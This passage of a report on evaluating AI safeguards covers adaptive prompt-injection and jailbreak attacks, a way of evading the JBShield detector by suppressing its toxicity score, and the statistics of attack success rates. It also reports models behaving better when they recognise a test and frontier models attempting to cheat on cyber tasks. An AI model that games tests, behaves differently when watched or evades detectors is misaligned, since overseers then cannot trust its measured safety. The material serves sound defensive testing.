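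On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on about 38 of the 80 combinations with Spotlighting, compared with about 60 without it. This also complicates Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences made the system no more robust than having no defence, although that conclusion fits the other three models. The drop is too large to ignore, but the search gives quite different results from run to run and the team ran each combination only once, so someone should repeat the test before recommending Spotlighting to owners of that model.

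People did better than the search program. On each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since it counts hundreds of contestants as one attacker. Of the three contestants who tried all 29, the best succeeded 75% of the time and the other two scored lower than the program. None of the contestants knew whether they were facing a defence.

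The contest also shows how much the two kinds of success rate can differ. Only 0.4% of submissions worked against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, compared with 11.1% when MELON was off. A vendor could advertise the 0.4%, even though contestants eventually beat every challenge. Rates per submission also depend heavily on who enters and how much they practise. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a higher share of submissions worked with Spotlighting on (43.7%) than with it off (28.8%), though Spotlighting probably wasn't helping the contestants.

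Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences. In designs such as CaMeL, software fixes the assistant's sequence of actions before the assistant reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add a new action. The attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The team objects that these designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. Several members of the team helped to design CaMeL. Their success against all twelve defences they tested therefore applies to defences that depend on a model telling good text from bad, and provides little evidence about defences that restrict what the assistant can do.

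### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a jailbreak detector that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. It calculates two scores, one for how "toxic" the prompt looks and one for how much it looks like a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. Its inventors tested it against an adaptive attack and reported that the attack had a 0% success rate on the small model Llama 3 8B.

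Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, couldn't repeat that adaptive attack because the inventors hadn't described it in detail or released the code. A standard gradient-based attack also failed when they tried it. They then weakened the model's tendency to refuse, which produced harmful answers, but the detector caught nearly all the attempts. Finally, they did this while also trying to push the toxic score below its threshold. They didn't need to lower the jailbreak score, because JBShield flags a prompt only when both scores are above their thresholds. In their best configuration, the detector found signs of a jailbreak in every attempt but toxicity in none, so it flagged nothing.

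They report a success rate of 53.4% against the detector. JBShield has a second part that steers the model's activations towards safety, and with both parts on, the rate was 30.7%. They also recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts and ran a new attack on each version. The rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%, so the flaw lies in the design rather than in one poor choice of setting.

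The percentages leave out harmful requests for which the attack program produced no candidate text. The combined attack produced candidates for 88 of 100 requests, so its 53.4% success rate means it succeeded on 47. Derya and Sunar had also tried an attack that only lowered the toxic score. It produced candidates for 94 requests and succeeded on 50% of them, which is also 47. The combined attack was better by their measure, but an attacker with a list of 100 requests would have done equally well with either.

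Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which takes readings at three layers of the model and five positions in the prompt. It flags a prompt if the pattern of these fifteen readings resembles neither ordinary prompts nor openly harmful ones. To evade it, an attacker has to suppress the model's refusal while keeping the readings normal, and these aims conflict. RTV caught all 164 prompts from the earlier attack. Derya and Sunar then designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps.

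This is a much better test than most inventors give their own work, but only RTV's designers have attacked it, and only on one small model. JBShield was in roughly the same position when its inventors reported 0%. RTV's designers capped the attack at 600 steps per request, and the average request used 514.5, so many runs stopped because they hit the limit. A higher limit may not have helped the attack much, since successful runs took only 181 steps on average. RTV was also worse than JBShield at catching some familiar attacks. For example, when a language model rewrote the request in natural prose, RTV caught 58% of attacks and JBShield caught 77%.

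### A procedure for adaptive testing

An outsider can follow much the same steps for a chatbot filter as for an image classifier.

1. Reproduce the vendor's result with the vendor's own attack. Athalye and colleagues did this with thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel's shade into a row of ones and zeros. They got the 80% accuracy that its inventors had reported, then ran their own attack on the same model and got 30%. Because they had matched the first figure, nobody could put the second down to a faulty copy. If testers can't match the vendor's figure, they should find out why before going further.

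2. Measure the system without the safeguard, using the same attacks. Testers should also include any simpler protection that the safeguard is supposed to improve on. The inventors of thermometer encoding had combined it with adversarial training. On its own, adversarial training kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the new defence had made the classifier easier to fool.

3. Design an attack for this safeguard. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper and its code for reasons why the defence might fail, tested those ideas one at a time, and made an attack more complicated only when a simple version didn't work. They found that elaborate defences often depend on one or two components, and that attacking just those can be enough. Testers should also record what the attacker knew. The search attack beat MELON 76% of the time on one model when it had no information about the defence, and 95% of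 the time when it knew the design.

4. Raise the budget until further attempts stop helping, then switch to another family of attack. In the 2025 study the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts out of a possible 800. At that point the testers have learned the limits of one attack. People then succeeded in every scenario they shared with the search, including those where it had given up. A vendor's test that ends while the success rate is still climbing reveals mainly how much the vendor chose to spend.

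5. Read the successes. Attack programs learn to please whatever scores them. Against StruQ, one program discovered that repeating a phrase many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score without showing anything useful about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. Testers should check a sample of the failures too. In the contest, the automatic scoring sometimes went wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals.

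6. Measure what the safeguard does to legitimate requests, at exactly the settings used in the attacks. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters. But with PIGuard on, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it. RTV's perfect score against the earlier attack came at a setting that wrongly flags about 5% of other prompts. At 1% it caught 81% of the attacks.

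If the vendor changes the safeguard in response, the testers have to return to the third step. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that takes account of the finished defence, and the old attack was designed for the previous version. Rerunning it is a useful quick check that the vendor fixed the reported flaw, but it can't show that the new version is robust.

The procedure takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, so a tester with little money may have to stop early. The tester should then report the number of attempts and hours spent, so readers can judge how determined an attacker the test represents.

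### Do real attackers have unlimited budgets?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of resources, because a vendor can't choose who attacks its product. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't stronger if it merely makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

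A company that runs a chatbot could reasonably object that most people who try to misuse it will give up long before 800 attempts. Those who persist risk losing their accounts, a risk absent from these experiments. The search program also received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, while a customer typically sees only a refusal. The team tested most of the defences one at a time, though a careful vendor would use several together and watch for suspicious patterns.

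The team accepts part of this. They describe filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers but warn that stacking them doesn't solve the problem, and their attacks got through some combinations. With PIGuard in front of MetaSecAlign, for example, the search still succeeded on 64% of goals, compared with 96% for MetaSecAlign alone. The second layer helped, but 64% is still far too high to support a claim that the assistant resists prompt injection.

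For many buyers, the effort needed to break in would be more informative than a success rate measured without a budget limit. The 2025 study reports a simple measure of this effort, the median number of attempts before the first success. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out goals the search never achieved, so they understate the benefit of the stronger defences. Even so, an automated attacker could make 46 attempts very cheaply.

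How much the extra effort for attackers matters depends on the harm. A thief choosing among thousands of email assistants will probably go after an easier one, but somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once and may be willing to spend months trying.

### Hours and dollars to break a deployed model

UK AISI measures how long its experts take to get past the safeguards of models that companies have released or are about to release. When it was still called the AI Safety Institute, its testers could do this easily. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reported that four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when the testers repeated basic attacks five times.

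By December 2025 some models had become much harder to jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compared two models released six months apart and found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) said the time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours, a 42-fold increase. AISI's testers later needed a similar time, six hours, for GPT-5.5, but the times depend on the type of request, so we can't tell from them whether progress has stalled.

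The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The institute's own wording covers only two models and certain categories of malicious request. Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of requests related to biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few categories. A vendor that published only the five-hour figure would mislead readers about the rest of its product.

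More capable models aren't automatically safer. Across the models tested, capability benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Models with freely available weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so for now it is more practical to measure how long a deployed model takes to break than to ask whether it can be broken.

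The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is an imperfect measure of its strength, because it depends on the expert and their tools. In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. Once a program can do work that used to take an expert seven hours, an attacker who has the program no longer needs those seven hours of expert work. Any such figure needs a date, and testers have to measure it again when attack methods improve.

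Money is easier to compare across methods because it can cover both labour and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research group FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and found that the costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. If that is the highest cost in the comparison, the cheapest model cost less than $140 to break.

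The $14,000 figure depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a cheaper method may exist. Still, a hundredfold difference between products under the same tests is useful to a buyer, even if every figure later turns out to be too high. Success rates measured without a budget limit would not show that difference if they eventually reached 100% for all four models.

Prize contests give another, cruder estimate of what a successful attack costs. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, participants beat 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes, or $500 per challenge. That figure leaves out the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing, and people also enter such contests for fun or reputation, so a criminal hiring the same skills would presumably have to pay more.

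All these figures measure the cost of finding a jailbreak for the first time. Reusing a jailbreak that someone else found costs almost nothing. Suppose a gang spends $14,000 on a universal jailbreak and sells it to 1,000 people before the vendor notices. The jailbreak has cost $14 per user, but it would have cost $1,400 per user if the vendor had blocked it after ten sales. Two products that are equally hard to break can therefore carry very different risks. To tell them apart, testers would have to measure how quickly each vendor detects and blocks a working jailbreak.

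## How many trials are needed and what the numbers show

If testers attack a chatbot 300 times and never get through, they have measured an attack success rate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. A safeguard that fails once in every 500 attempts on average would block all 300 attacks more than half the time.

### What 300 failed attacks rule out

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All n attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To put an upper bound on p, testers ask how high it could be before a run of n failures became too unlikely, usually less than 5%:

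(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logs gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 failed attempts, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%.

If no failures occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give for more than 30 trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero.

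According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's system card reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack.

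The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the sample. In the 2025 re-test of twelve defences, the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini failed on all 80 combinations of task and goal, so the rule of three would have put its success rate below 4%, yet the adaptive search reached 75%. More trials of the fixed attack would have lowered the bound without showing how well the adaptive search would do.

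The attack success rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Both figures are for the model without extra safeguards.

### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

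Real attempts are rarely independent, which can greatly change how many goals an attacker achieves. For example, an attacker might try each of 100 goals 100 times, with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every goal has a 1% success rate and the attempts are independent, the attacker will achieve about 63 goals. If attempts at one goal always succeed and attempts at the other 99 always fail, the attacker will achieve only one. If exactly one of 100 tricks works on each goal, the average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who tries every trick on every goal will achieve all 100.

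The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column shows what the first figure would imply if attempts were independent and all targets were equally hard.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Calculated from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

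The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred, probably because targets differ in difficulty. Attempts on the easy ones succeed early, so later attempts go mostly to targets where they rarely or never succeed.

Testers who can't afford 1,000 attempts per goal may want to predict the result from fewer. The obvious method is to estimate each goal's success rate from, say, 100 attempts and apply the formula to each goal separately. But a goal that resisted all 100 then gets an estimated rate of zero and stays at zero forever, so the prediction tends to be too low. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives a simple rule:

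share of goals unbroken after N attempts ≈ share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α

Testers estimate α from how much success rates vary between goals. In experiments with 159 harmful requests, this method used the first 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. For Claude Opus 4.5, the share of unbroken targets fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after a hundred. If the share fell by the same factor again, about 21% of targets would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues tried the method on only two fairly weak models, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't learn from failures.

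They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attack text succeeded more often on the first attempt, but randomly altering letters in the request succeeded more often within 15 attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily published comparisons mix up the success rate for a single try with the success rate over many tries. One earlier paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its own attack counted as successful if the best of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the rival got a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

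Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a setting that makes answers more random. They got at least one success on 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, many of the 17 jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model with about 50 tries. The two teams used different automated judges, and some of the "harmful" requests were as mild as asking for tips on adult dating apps. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works within 50 attempts should show that it succeeds more often than sending the same request 50 times without it.

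Vendors' figures need the same care. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that an average of 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection. In the Gray Swan results quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against the same model and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. A buyer who compared OpenAI's 3.77% per attempt with Anthropic's 2.0% within 15 attempts would wrongly think the two models were close.

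### Detecting a rise from 2% to 5%

Suppose testers measure a safeguard in two waves and want to know whether it has become worse. They first have to choose the smallest change they want to detect, here a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 5%. They also choose a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. (Testing every month creates more chances for false alarms.)

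The number of independent trials in each wave is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle part of the formula measures how much the two results vary by chance. The formula gives about 585 trials per wave, and a slightly more careful version gives 588, so testers should plan for about 590. With only 100 per wave, they would miss the rise about four times in five. Detecting a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%, would take about 3,800 per wave.

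*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of this calculation for language models. Anthropic's Miller complained that developers usually highlighted the highest score without testing whether its lead over the others could be due to chance. In his example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions, more than the 590 here because his scores vary more.

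Miller also advises comparing two models question by question on the same set. If both models tend to miss the same questions, much of the random variation cancels out. In one of his examples, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third. Using the same prompts in two waves of an attack test can have the same effect.

### Twenty-five repeats of the same prompt

API calls are cheap and good prompts take work to write, so testers often send each prompt many times. The repeats aren't independent, because a prompt that worked once will probably work again. The within-prompt correlation measures this dependence. It is 0 if all prompts have the same success rate and 1 if each prompt either always works or never does.

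The design effect is the factor by which repeats increase the number of calls needed:

design effect = 1 + (repeats per prompt − 1) × correlation

With 25 repeats of each prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between repeats, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.3 = 8.2. Testers who would need 590 independent trials therefore need about 4,800 calls, spread over 194 prompts.

| Repeats per prompt | Design effect | Prompts needed | Total calls |
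|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 260 | 1,300 |
| 25 | 8.2 | 194 | 4,850 |
| 100 | 30.7 | 182 | 18,200 |

Five repeats per prompt cut the number of prompts needed by more than half. Going from 25 to 100 repeats saves only another 12 prompts and requires more than 13,000 extra calls. Testers should estimate the correlation in a small pilot before choosing the number of repeats.

Repeating prompts also makes a result of zero successful attacks weaker evidence. If the 300 failed attacks were 12 prompts sent 25 times each, they would be equivalent to about 37 independent trials at this correlation, and the upper bound on the success rate would rise from 1% to about 8%.

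The same problem arises with different prompts that share a source, such as translations or variants of one template. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to be off by chance, was three times as large when he allowed for questions sharing a passage. The variance was therefore about nine times as large (a design effect of about 9), so the questions gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

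*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. With enough repeats, testers can measure accuracy on the fixed set as precisely as they like. Their estimate of accuracy on all similar questions also depends on which questions they chose, so they need more questions to make it precise. A vendor's claim about a safeguard is almost always of this broader kind, since attackers can use prompts other than the 194 tested.

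NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that publication, describes two tasks on which a group of models had the same average score, roughly 83%. On the table-reading task, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question again, but their scores varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore add less information on that task than on the other.

Official guidance doesn't yet cover attacks. A 2026 NIST draft deals with automated benchmarks, and a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, explicitly excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming. Testers can borrow the statistical formulas from these documents, but those assume that prompts are a random sample from a fixed population, whereas attackers choose their prompts. An uncertainty interval calculated from a set of attack prompts therefore applies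 only to prompts the same testers might have written.

### Judges that make mistakes

Nobody wants to read 4,850 answers, so testers usually have another language model judge whether each attack succeeded. Two numbers describe such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate mixes real successes with false positives:

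observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 5% of attempts as successful and has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected success rate is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 23 succeed. The judge flags 21 of those and 29 of the 977 failures, so more than half of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 97% of attempts correctly.

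To estimate the two values, people label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and testers count how often the verdicts match the labels. Real successes are rare, so a random sample may contain very few. If testers add answers the judge flagged to find more, they have to weight the sample to correct for that, or the judge will appear to miss fewer successes than it does.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry the uncertainty from this sample into the result. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

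[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, n the number of independent trials, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. People have labelled m₀ failed attacks and m₁ successful ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction.

The corrected rate of 2.3% has an interval from 0% to 4.9%, based on 4,850 calls (equivalent to 591 independent trials) and hand labels for 600 failures and 60 successes. Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples raises the upper limit to 5.1%. Nearly all the uncertainty about the judge comes from its specificity, because failures are so common that a small error in the estimated false positive rate changes the corrected rate a lot. For these numbers, the recommended ratio under Lee and colleagues' method is about ten labelled failures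 for every labelled success.

Their comparison with human labelling is less encouraging for testers of good safeguards. By their criterion, the judge in this example isn't accurate enough for such a low rate, and testers would get a narrower interval by ignoring it and having people label the same number of randomly chosen answers.

It is usually better to use the judge as a filter and have people read every answer it flags, here about 243. That removes the false positives, so testers only need to correct for the successes the judge missed. It also reduces the number of trials needed. With the judge alone, even if its error rates are known and constant, detecting a rise from 2% to 5% takes about 1,300 independent trials instead of 590. With people checking the flags, it takes about 650.

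Reading the flagged answers matters even more for rates per goal. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of failures will flag at least one answer for 53% of the prompts that never worked over 25 independent repeats. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the success rate from repeating unchanged requests depended on the judge. It was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 evaluated the answers, and about 42% when people reviewed them informally.

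A judge can also make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. A judge that is right 80% of the time on each can still give measured rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it produces more false positives on the first.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which one judge's error rates differed between two models compared on biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. Using a single set of error rates for both models could make the worse model look better, with high apparent confidence. Testers should therefore label separate samples for each system, and for each type of attack if the answers look different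 from one type to another.

### A results table that a reader can check

In this invented test, the testers sent each of 194 harmful requests to a chatbot 25 times. They estimated the within-prompt correlation and the judge's error rates in a pilot on the same chatbot.

| Item | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| System and attack | Dated snapshot, API, filters on; requests unchanged between repeats | |
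| Calls | 4,850 | 194 × 25 |
| Equivalent independent trials | 591 | 4,850 / 8.2, for a correlation of 0.3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 243 (5.0%) | 243 / 4,850 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 54 of 60 real successes |
| Judge's specificity | 0.97 | 582 of 600 failures |
| Success rate per attempt, judge alone | 2.3% (95% interval 0% to 4.9%) | (0.050 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 |
| Flagged answers confirmed by people | 101 | |
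| Success rate per attempt, people checking flags | 2.3% (1.0% to 3.6%) | 101 / 4,850 / 0.90 |
| Requests that worked at least once in 25 tries | 26, or 13% (9% to 18%) | 26 / 194, confirmed successes only |
| False refusal rate | 4% (2% to 6%) | 12 of 300 ordinary requests, sent once each |

A reader can redo the arithmetic from the table but can't check the correlation of 0.3 without the result of every call. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the logged data from earlier work wasn't detailed enough to reanalyse. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing one line per call, with a prompt number, the judge's verdict and any human label, even if they keep the harmful text private.

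## Systems that behave differently when they are tested

The statistics for attack success rates apply to ordinary use only if a system responds to a tester's requests as it does to anyone else's. Some systems don't, and the best documented example is a car. Running more trials on such a system only gives a more precise measurement of how it behaves under test.

### Three diesel cars in California

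US regulators certify a car's emissions mainly in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. European researchers had found that diesel cars on certain road routes emitted on average four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, therefore hired West Virginia University to measure emissions on American roads.

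For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) installed portable exhaust analysers in three cars and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down mountains. They checked beforehand that none of the cars showed a fault. Two of the cars also went through the standard test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB). The limit in that test is 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

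| Car | How it removes NOx | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A trap that stores NOx | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea injection | No laboratory test | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hills |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory, even though the road drives began with a warm engine and the laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions.

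The choice of road also affected the results. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so it could have passed a test done only on flat motorways.

These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Emission controls work less well at some exhaust temperatures, car A emitted more NOx while it was cleaning its soot filter, and car C also did badly on hills. The researchers limited their conclusions to the three cars. The project award was about $69,387, according to team member Thiruvengadam (2019).

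WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens. The university had no power to make Volkswagen explain the discrepancy it had measured, but regulators did. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the study with prompting further investigation by CARB and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which demanded an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device. The EPA also said that it would not certify the company's 2016 diesels, which halted their sale in the US, according to the Congressional Research Service.

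EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in about 590,000 cars detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. NOx emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

### Road tests without a fixed route

A week after accusing Volkswagen, EPA (2015) wrote to carmakers that, in addition to the standard cycles, it might test any vehicle under conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal use. The letter did not give carmakers a list of these conditions to prepare for. CARB also announced enhanced diesel testing. In November, CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations* reported test evidence of defeat devices in Volkswagen's larger 3.0-litre engines, which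 the EPA says emitted up to nine times the standard.

Europe had started earlier, when the European Commission set up a working group on road tests in January 2011. ICCT (2014) gathered data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. The Commission concluded in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) that cars emitted substantially more in real driving than on the official laboratory cycle, particularly NOx from diesels. It then set a binding limit on road emissions, equal to the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km multiplied by a conformity factor.

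The factor was 2.1 at first, which allowed 168 mg/km and gave manufacturers time to adapt. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the rules, lists the later factors as 1.43 (about 114 mg/km) and then 1.10 (88 mg/km). Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues (2018) explain in *Framework for the assessment of PEMS (Portable Emissions Measurement Systems) uncertainty* that part of the factor is a margin for portable equipment, which measures less precisely than a laboratory. In 2020 the EU's research centre estimated that a margin of 0.32 would be enough, and a year later it lowered the estimate to 0.23, so regulators could tighten the test as the instruments improved.

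No two road trips are identical, and a driver who wants a car to fail can accelerate wildly. The rules therefore limit driving style and how much the route climbs. Manufacturers know what makes a trip valid but can't rehearse the exact trip. The European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) updated the checks on cars already in use so that they would also limit emissions in real driving. According to DieselNet, these checks apply for five years or 100,000 km.

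### Rerouting, tuning and recognition

A chatbot can also do better in a test than with customers. The provider may treat the tester's requests differently, the developer may have tuned the system to a known test, or the model itself may detect that it is being tested. Only different treatment by the provider necessarily involves deceiving the tester.

A provider that wants to save money could serve a cheap model to customers and send suspected audits to a better one. Zhu and colleagues designed their identity test for such a provider, which they assume can choose the model based on the prompt and on earlier requests. Repeated prompts are especially easy to spot, since providers already store work on recent prompts to avoid repeating it.

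Suppose a provider serves customers a model with an attack success rate of 5%, but answers the test requests it recognises with a better model whose rate is 1%. If it recognises half of the test requests, the tester will measure 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tester will measure 1% and learn nothing about the model customers get. Zhu and colleagues treat this switching as a risk to guard against and don't report any provider doing it. Several audits have found endpoints that differ from the advertised model, but that doesn't show that anyone treated auditors differently from customers.

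Tuning a system to a known test is much more ordinary than programming it to detect one. The EU repeatedly tightened its laboratory limits on NOx from diesel cars, but emissions on the road didn't fall by as much. Engineers can produce such a gap just by optimising for the published test cycle. AI systems have similar gaps. The prompt-injection defence MetaSecAlign resisted a fixed attack far better than an adaptive one, and the version of Llama 4 that Meta customised did better on a leaderboard than the version it released.

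Meta customised Llama 4 deliberately, but the MetaSecAlign result is much weaker evidence of motive. Developers should block known attacks, and a system that blocks only those will score well on an old test even if nobody trained it on the test's prompts.

A model can also pick up on signs of a test on its own. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes told testers it thought they were testing it, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal activity they had linked to recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more. This is better evidence than the model's remarks, because whether a model mentions a test may not show whether the test changed its behaviour.

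Behaving differently when tested is weak evidence of intent. Tests often contain implausible scenarios, and a model trained on many descriptions of safety tests may behave well simply because a prompt resembles one. To show that a model was hiding something, researchers would need evidence that it was pursuing a goal that the good behaviour served. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an earlier AISI report on tests for scheming, which means a model secretly doing things its developers don't want. According to the report, many such tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions.

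If customers get harmful answers more often than testers do, the published rate is wrong for customers, whether or not anyone intended the difference. The reason for the difference matters when deciding how to fix it and whether to accuse anyone.

### What cheating does to a score

Cheating on a test usually makes a model look more capable, whereas a model that recognises a safety test tends to look better behaved. AISI's July 2026 post *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules.

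In AISI's cyber tasks, a model must find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. The model may hack only within set limits. AISI used an automated monitor to check the record of each run for violations. It refined the monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it against examples people had found, but the monitor can still miss cases, so the violation counts are lower bounds.

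Every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, although nobody had prompted it to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
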